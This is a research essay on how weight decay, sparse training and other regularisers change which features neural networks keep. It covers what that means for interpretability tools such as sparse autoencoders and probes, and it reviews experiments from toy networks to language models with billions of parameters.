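Weight decay was not designed to make networks interpretable, and its L2 penalty does not favour keeping a feature in one activation over spreading it across many. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has to read a feature of strength 1. If the feature sits in one activation, the neuron needs one weight of 1. If the feature is spread evenly over 100 activations, at 0.1 each, the neuron needs 100 weights of 0.1. The sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases, but the number of nonzero weights rises from 1 to 100, so a limit on that number strongly favours keeping the feature in one activation.

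In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied such a limit to language models at OpenAI. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In most places in the network, they also kept only about a quarter of the activations. Applying the limit during training lets the network learn to work within it, unlike pruning a finished model.

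To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary, dense models with the same loss on the training text.

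The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit gave a better test, because Gao and colleagues could use it to predict mistakes that nobody had yet observed. This circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so the signal should fade in a long list. When they gave the complete model longer nested lists, it did start closing them with too few brackets. Longer lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore applies to the complete model and not only to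 the pruned one.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models.

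Gao and colleagues did not measure which features a sparse model loses as its predictions get worse. If it behaves like the toy networks with too few dimensions, it loses the rare and unimportant features first. A very readable model might then lack the rare feature that an overseer is looking for.

### Are the small circuits real?

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiment with simple stories and reported the results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. But the pruned circuits often worked differently from the full model.

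In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to continue with "him". The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 produced a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of these circuits relied on that shortcut and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model did not depend on it and still got 81% of those sentences right.

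Pruning could even produce a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Normalisation helps to explain why so few nodes are enough. Pruning makes the final activation vector shorter, and the last normalisation step scales it back up, which amplifies the weak signal from a few nodes. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

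These results give reason to distrust the circuit sizes, but not necessarily sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. The researcher suspects that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful but required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of pruned circuits. They had a language model write a short account of when a given weight matters, then tested that account on new text from the whole training distribution. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports that 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had accounts that passed, compared with 5–9% in two dense models. This supports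 the view that sparse training makes the model itself more readable, although most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no verified explanation.

Sparse models may also help people study dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important subject such as deception. Developers would then not have to deploy the sparse model, but an overseer would have to check that the bridge carries the feature they care about.

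### Training a model to suit the tool

Developers can also put the interpretability tool into the training objective. For example, they can train the language model and a set of SAEs together, adding the SAEs' reconstruction error and sparsity penalty to the model's loss. The reconstruction error has to be measured relative to the size of the activations, because otherwise the model could reduce it by making all its activations smaller.

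One such experiment used a four-layer model trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. To check that the model itself had changed, the researchers discarded the SAEs from training and fitted new ones. At the same sparsity, the new SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than SAEs fitted to an ordinary model, though the gain was unreliable at one layer. The model's loss was also slightly lower than without the penalty. However, the small dataset was easy to overfit, so almost any regulariser might have helped.

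The model changed, but its features may not have become clearer. Training can lower the combined loss by making features sparser and easier to separate, by merging two features that often occur together, or by dropping a feature that adds more to the SAE penalty than it takes off the prediction loss. All three can improve the SAE's scores. Because training optimised those scores, they are no longer independent evidence of readability. Probes for features that people chose beforehand, particularly rare features, would be a better test.

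*SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) regularises superposition directly in a one-layer transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. One penalty discourages overlap between the representations of important words, and another encourages overlap between words that attend strongly to each other. A small masking network, trained with the classifier, selects the important words.

Their measure of readability depends on "capacity", the share of a direction that a word has to itself. They deleted the 30% of words with the highest capacity and measured the drop in accuracy. On one set of reviews, the regularised model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, while an ordinary transformer's fell only from 80.1% to 76.6%. Deleting words at random lowered both models' accuracy by about 3 points, so the regularised model was not simply more fragile, and capacity had become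 a good guide to the words it uses.

But the penalties and the score use closely related quantities, so an improvement is to be expected, and it doesn't require untangling anything. For word i with representation **h**ᵢ, capacity is

(**h**ᵢ·**h**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**h**ᵢ·**h**ⱼ)².

Suppose two words in a text have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8. Each word then has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61. If the network halves the length of the second vector, the first word's capacity rises to 0.86, although the two directions overlap as much as before. The masking network can shorten the vectors of unimportant words in this way. Even without the two penalties, it raised the accuracy drop from 3.5 to 4.9 points on these reviews, and from 4.0 to 8.1 on a second set.

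Measures of interpretability can also disagree about the same model. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained vision transformers with a loss that encourages related neurons to sit near one another on an imaginary map. They copied activations from one run of the model into another to see which groups of neurons were enough to change its answer. Neighbouring groups had 2.79 times the effect of random groups of the same size. SAEs needed 11% fewer active latents per input, but the share of dead latents rose 19-fold. Scores for how clearly single neurons responded to one concept didn't change.

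Dead latents alone would suggest that the training did harm, and single neurons alone would show no effect. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the usual neuron scores miss a real improvement in how the model organises its circuits. But random groups are a weak comparison. The loss makes neighbouring neurons alike, so a group of neighbours naturally carries more of one signal than neurons picked from across the map. Comparing the group of neighbours with the best group of the same size in an ordinary model would show whether the circuits had become smaller or only easier to locate.

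### Anchoring a concept to a known direction

Making a feature easier to locate is valuable in itself, because it saves overseers from having to search for it. Developers can try to set a feature's location by choosing a direction before training and adding a penalty that pulls the model's representations of labelled examples of the concept towards that direction.

In a small experiment that illustrates the method, a network compressed colours into four numbers and then rebuilt them. One penalty pulled red towards the point (1, 0, 0, 0). Others kept vivid colours in the first two dimensions, held every representation near length one and pushed different colours apart. The labels were deliberately unreliable, so even pure red was labelled red only about half the time. Red still ended up near that point, and the other hues formed a colour wheel with it.

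The penalties account for part of this, because vectors of length one in a plane must lie on a circle. The order of the hues came from the task, since the network needs similar representations for similar colours to rebuild them. Colours suit the method unusually well because they have only three dimensions and a natural arrangement. Nobody knows whether a concept such as malice has a comparable structure in a language model.

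An anchor also does not guarantee that the network stores the concept nowhere else, because the penalty only requires labelled examples to lie near the chosen direction. Examples of a kind of malice missing from the labels might not lie near that direction. Watching the anchor is not enough if a new probe still finds the concept after an overseer deletes the anchored direction, or if the deletion hardly changes the model's behaviour. Fixing one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions leaves plenty of room for other features, but anchoring many concepts could force apart features that the model would otherwise combine.

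### Neurons that respond to one class

The simplest kind of readable network would have neurons that each respond to one thing. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers benefit from something like this. For each neuron they calculated a class selectivity index,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Adding the average index to the loss, with a positive or negative sign, let them push selectivity down or up in the whole network except its output layer.

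Reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 kinds of image, reducing the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing the index by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest, accuracy in the ResNet-18 fell to about 25%.

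A network could reduce such a penalty just by moving class information from single neurons to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of activations with the highest selectivity. In most layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not merely moved the information into combinations. The maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which suggests that the penalty mostly changed how those layers encoded class information. The network still classified images well, so the class remained available even though single neurons no longer showed it. An auditor who inspected neurons one at a time could easily have mistaken this for a loss of information.

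Class selectivity is a narrow kind of readability, so the harm from promoting it doesn't mean that every readable network must be less accurate. A neuron that detects wheels is easy to understand but responds to cars, buses and bicycles. If it is fully active for five of ten classes and inactive for the rest, its selectivity index is only 0.38. A penalty that pushed the index towards 1 would discourage that neuron and favour neurons that each respond to a single class. The network would then lose a feature that several classes share, and an overseer would learn little from its neurons that the output didn't already show.

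## Do findings from small models hold for large, deep networks?

Most of the evidence that training removes features comes from toy networks and small image classifiers. A large language model is far wider and deeper, has residual connections, and predicts the next token instead of one of a few labels. It also trains on most of its data about once and goes through long post-training. Some of these differences lower the risk of losing features and others raise it.

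### One pass over the data

An image classifier trained on the same pictures hundreds of times eventually stops making mistakes on them. The loss then provides very little gradient, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights the classifier no longer needs. A language model always makes some mistakes because text can't be predicted perfectly, so features that help with prediction keep receiving gradients that maintain them.

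D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay helps image classifiers and language models in different ways. In image classifiers, it stops the training loss from falling to zero. This keeps the gradients noisy, which steers training towards networks whose outputs change less when the weights change slightly. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text, in close to a single pass. Even without weight decay, it predicted new text about as well as its training text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss, because smaller weights make each update proportionally larger. When they removed weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to keep that proportion the same, they got the same loss curve.

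D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". If it only adjusts the learning rate, the earlier threshold formulas may have little bearing on language models. But this experiment compared losses, and two models with the same loss curve can hold different features. D'Angelo and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran no truly large experiments.

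In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. More weight decay made the representations more linearly separable, which should help probes. It also constrained the attention matrices and reduced overfitting. With 20 training tokens per parameter, pretraining loss was lowest at a decay of 0.5 to 1.0, well above the usual 0.1. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0.

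In four of the five groups of models, the setting that gave the best performance after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the best pretraining loss, and in the fifth the two were equal. A developer who follows this result may therefore accept slightly worse text prediction to get a model that fine-tunes better. The earlier experiments on rare tokens suggest that much of the extra loss could come from worse predictions of information the model seldom needs.

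Very rare features are also at a disadvantage when the model sees each text only once. In the GPT-2 runs, the peak learning rate was 0.0006, weight decay was usually 0.1 and each step covered 65,536 tokens. At those settings, a weight that receives no gradient loses 63% of its size in about 17,000 steps, or 1.1 billion tokens. If a feature has its own weights and occurs less than once in that many tokens, most of what the model learned about it fades between appearances. Repeated passes over the data would refresh it. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that weight decay makes models forget more of the benchmark questions that had leaked into their training data. Training in one pass should therefore lower the risk for features the model uses regularly and raise it for the rarest ones.

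### Number of classes, width and the tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* suggests that many layers in deep classifiers add little to accuracy. The researchers attached a linear probe to every layer of a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, and the probe first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7. The later layers, called the tunnel, compressed the representations into about as many dimensions as there were classes. Adding layers to a fully connected network only made the tunnel longer. The compression appeared within the first 75 training steps, far too early for weight decay to be the main cause.

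If this held for all networks, most layers of a very deep network would belong to the tunnel. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* tested it with 8,604 probes on 64 networks, most of them trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. In 39 networks, a probe near the output was less than 80% as accurate as a probe at the best layer on image datasets the networks had not been trained on. It was at least 95% as accurate in only four.

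The number of classes had the largest effect on this ratio. Spreading the same 10,000 training images over more classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Randomly cropping and flipping the images raised the average ratio from 64% to 78%. Increasing the depth from 11 to 17 layers lowered the ratio from 89% to 69%. Of eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only the two ResNet-50 models had tunnels, and both were weak.

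The larger dataset also reversed one of the original conclusions. In both studies, researchers trained a network on one set of classes and then on another. They then combined the early layers from the first stage with the tunnel from the second. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set stayed at about 92%, so the tunnel seemed to contain nothing specific to either set. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 74% to 54%.

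A language model has tens of thousands of tokens as classes and very varied inputs, so by this reasoning it should have little or no tunnel. The information floor for language models supports the same conclusion, but both tunnel studies used only images. Fine-tuning a language model to choose among a few labels would bring back the risk of a tunnel.

Wider networks should be less likely to lose features, since toy networks drop fewer as they get wider and real language models keep a vector for every token. But width doesn't prevent tunnels. In the VGG networks, widening the layers made the tunnel start slightly earlier.

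### Depth and the low-rank bias

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it passes on, and its singular values are the strengths at which it passes them on. Weight decay tends to lower the rank, and the effect grows with depth. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, starts from linear networks. To pass on a direction at strength s, a network with L layers needs a weight of s^(1/L) in each layer. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for the whole network is therefore

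L Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L).

With two layers, a direction at strength 0.01 incurs a weight decay penalty of 0.02, which is 1% of the penalty at full strength. With 20 layers, the penalty is 12.6, or 63% of its full-strength value. In a deep network, weight decay therefore penalises each direction by a nearly fixed amount, whether the feature is weak or strong.

Jacot proved a similar result for deep fully connected networks with ReLU-type activations. When the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, nearly all hidden layers hold only about as many dimensions as the task requires. In one experiment on a task that required two dimensions, deeper networks tended to reach lower ranks, but beyond 25 layers training failed and the weights went to zero.

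Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, reached a low-rank result without assuming that training finds the best solution. Weight decay gradually erases old weights, so a weight matrix consists mostly of recent gradients. Each example contributes a gradient of rank at most m, where m is the number of times the network applies the matrix to that example. With B examples per step, the matrix ends up within a relative distance ε of one whose rank is at most

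m B ln(2/ε) / (ηλ),

where ηλ is the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights. In their tests on ResNet-18, smaller batches, higher learning rates and more weight decay all lowered the rank, with only a marginal effect on generalisation.

This bound is too loose to usefully limit rank in language models. For D'Angelo's GPT-2, mB is 65,536 and ηλ is 0.00006. With ε = 0.1, the formula allows a rank of about 3 billion, but the model's layers have only 768 dimensions. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, proved that ReLU networks trained long enough with plain stochastic gradient descent and weight decay have weight matrices of approximately rank two. Their result does not predict the rank after a single pass over web text with Adam.

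### Residual connections

Keeping a feature through a deep fully connected network takes more total weight, partly because every layer needs weights to copy the feature to the next. A residual connection copies it without using any weights. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, studied networks between these two extremes, in which each layer loses a set fraction of the vector passed between layers and needs weights to restore any feature that is kept. The more of the vector was lost in total across the layers, the more the network behaved like a deep fully connected one, with low-dimensional representations in its middle layers.

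An ordinary residual network doesn't lose signal from layer to layer, but its outputs can grow during training, which Jacot and Kaiser show is equivalent to adding such a loss. In their formula, a tenfold increase in output size adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the effective depth. Outputs keep growing when a network can fit its labels perfectly. That isn't possible with ordinary text, so the effect should be weaker in language models.

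Residual connections should therefore remove much of the extra risk from depth. Evidence from image classifiers supports this. *The Tunnel Effect* reports that when residual connections were removed from ResNets, the tunnel started about two layers earlier and accuracy on new classes dropped more. With the connections in place, accuracy on new classes still fell in the later layers, so the protection is incomplete.

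### Weight decay in attention layers

The low-rank bias does reach language models through attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies a token's vector by two matrices in turn, and their product determines which features the head copies to later tokens. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that an L2 penalty on two such matrices has the same minima as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product.

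Suppose that, without a penalty, the best product of an attention head's weight matrices has singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In a simplified linear case with λ = 0.4, weight decay subtracts 0.4 from each and sets any negative result to zero. This leaves 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the head no longer passes on two of the five directions.

Weight decay pushes attention layers towards lower rank long before training has converged. Kobayashi and colleagues found this effect even when the model saw each example only once, and found signs of it in the published weights of LLaMA 2. The lower rank could harm language-model performance, and setting the attention layers' weight decay separately helped. So even if D'Angelo and colleagues are right about the loss curve, weight decay also changes what the attention layers can represent.

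If an attention head stops copying a feature to other tokens, the residual connection still carries it at the token where it arose, so a probe that reads every token might find it.

A newer method, described in *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), would extend this pressure to the rest of the network by subtracting directly from the singular values of each weight matrix. In LLaMA models with 124 to 500 million parameters, it made the weights easier to compress than ordinary weight decay did, at the same validation loss. But validation loss is a poor measure of effects on the rarest features.

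### Long post-training

Long post-training should raise the risk, because the target is narrower and representations have more time to drift. Weight decay itself is unlikely to add much, because most fine-tuning runs are too short for it to take effect.

Weight decay can even help preserve features when developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns only a correction to them, the product of two small matrices. Weight decay on those matrices shrinks the correction, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights. A similar pull protected representations in grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues, but their results on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder were less consistent.

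Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more weight decay learned new tasks better. These models may also lose old features more readily, which is another reason for caution. This remains an open question because the study's main comparisons measured performance on the new tasks.

### SAE errors by layer

Even if a large model keeps its features, the tools may work less well on it than on a small one, and differently at each layer. The error of a sparse autoencoder roughly follows

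error = A n^(−α) + B,

where n is the number of latents and B is the error that no number of latents can remove. Researchers at OpenAI had fitted this law at a single layer of GPT-4, where α was 0.181. At that rate, a dictionary eight times as large cuts the removable error by 31%. If α were 0.05, the cut would be only 10%.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the law at all 68 layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 published SAEs. Most layers had SAEs of only two dictionary sizes, so the fits there left out B. The exponent α was low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through each model, where it was close to the GPT-4 value.

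They compared these exponents with the shape of each layer's activations, including its intrinsic dimension (how many independent ways nearby activations vary) and curvature. An SAE reconstructs each activation by adding up a few fixed directions, so it fits a curved surface imperfectly. Curvature alone predicted α at held-out layers of the 9B model with an R² of 0.87. Curvature and dimension together also predicted whole blocks of held-out layers better than any formula based on depth.

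Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces and varied the two separately. Dimension mainly determined how quickly the reconstruction error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

We can't tell from reconstruction error which features an SAE missed, and the published SAEs had different training budgets at different sizes. But at layers where SAEs reconstruct poorly, an absent latent is weaker evidence that a feature was removed, and in Gemma the error was high in the middle layers, where overseers have good reason to look. The result also suggests another way regularisation could improve an SAE's fit without adding features, namely by flattening a layer's representations.

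### Evidence by model size

The table lists the main evidence by the largest model tested.

| Question | Source | Largest model | Were the true features known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features does a narrow network drop? | Guo and colleagues | Toy network with 10,000 features | Yes |
| Does fine-tuning erase representations? | Luo and colleagues, grammar experiment | 12.6 million parameters | Yes |
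| Do later layers of classifiers transfer worse? | *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* | About 90 million | Only image labels |
| How does weight decay act in one-pass training? | D'Angelo and colleagues | 124 million | No |
| Does weight decay hurt rare tokens? | Pinto and colleagues | 3 billion | Only tokens |
| How does weight decay in pretraining change a model? | Han and colleagues | 4 billion | No |
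| Do language models collapse? | Abrahao | 6.9 billion | Only tokens |
| What does a bottlenecked reward model keep? | Miao and colleagues | 7 billion | No |
| Where do SAEs reconstruct poorly? | Zaher and colleagues | 9 billion | No, except in the artificial data |
| Does model compression change refusals? | Elluru and colleagues | 13 billion | No, behaviour only |
| Do language models use superposition? | Liu, Liu and Gore | 70 billion | Only tokens |

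In a toy network, a researcher can list every feature and see which ones disappear, but these invented features may not behave like real ones. A large model learns real features, but nobody has a complete list of them, so researchers can only test for properties they have thought of or count latents in a dictionary that may be incomplete.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem as two limits on detail. Training limits how fine the distinctions a network represents can be, and the interpretability tool adds its own limit. Researchers can measure the two separately in a toy network, but in a large model they usually see only the combined result and can't tell which limit hid a missing feature. Greenspan and colleagues call for methods that give a guaranteed bound on how much the discarded detail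 could matter. They also point out that SAEs grew out of a hypothesis first confirmed in a toy setting, so toy results can lead to useful tools.

### An experiment to bridge the gap

Researchers could plant known features in realistic training data by mixing ordinary web text with a small share of documents, such as work reports, that another language model writes from a hidden script. The script would set several properties of each report, for example whether its author had actually run a test. Researchers would choose the probability that each property affects the wording of later sentences (one half, one in a hundred or zero) and how often the property occurs. If a 1-billion-parameter model were trained on 20 billion tokens, a property that occurred once per million tokens would appear 20,000 times, and one that occurred once per 100 million would appear 200 times.

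The researchers would train models of perhaps 100 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, with several levels of weight decay and several seeds. For each level, they would add a run without weight decay whose learning rate reproduces the same loss curve, as D'Angelo and colleagues did. They would then write new reports from the script, fit linear and nonlinear probes at every layer and at several tokens, and train SAEs on the same activations. Finally, they would repeat all the tests after a long post-training run on an unrelated task.

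If the threshold formulas carry over, properties that are rarer and affect the text less should disappear first, and results from the smallest models should predict the weight decay at which each property disappears from the larger ones. If the run without weight decay loses the same properties, the cause is the effective learning rate, not the penalty. Comparing the probes with the SAEs would help distinguish properties that were removed from those that were missed.

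Planted properties may be simpler than natural ones such as deception, and so easier for a model to keep. If regularisation removed the planted properties, that would therefore be stronger evidence about natural ones than if the planted properties survived.
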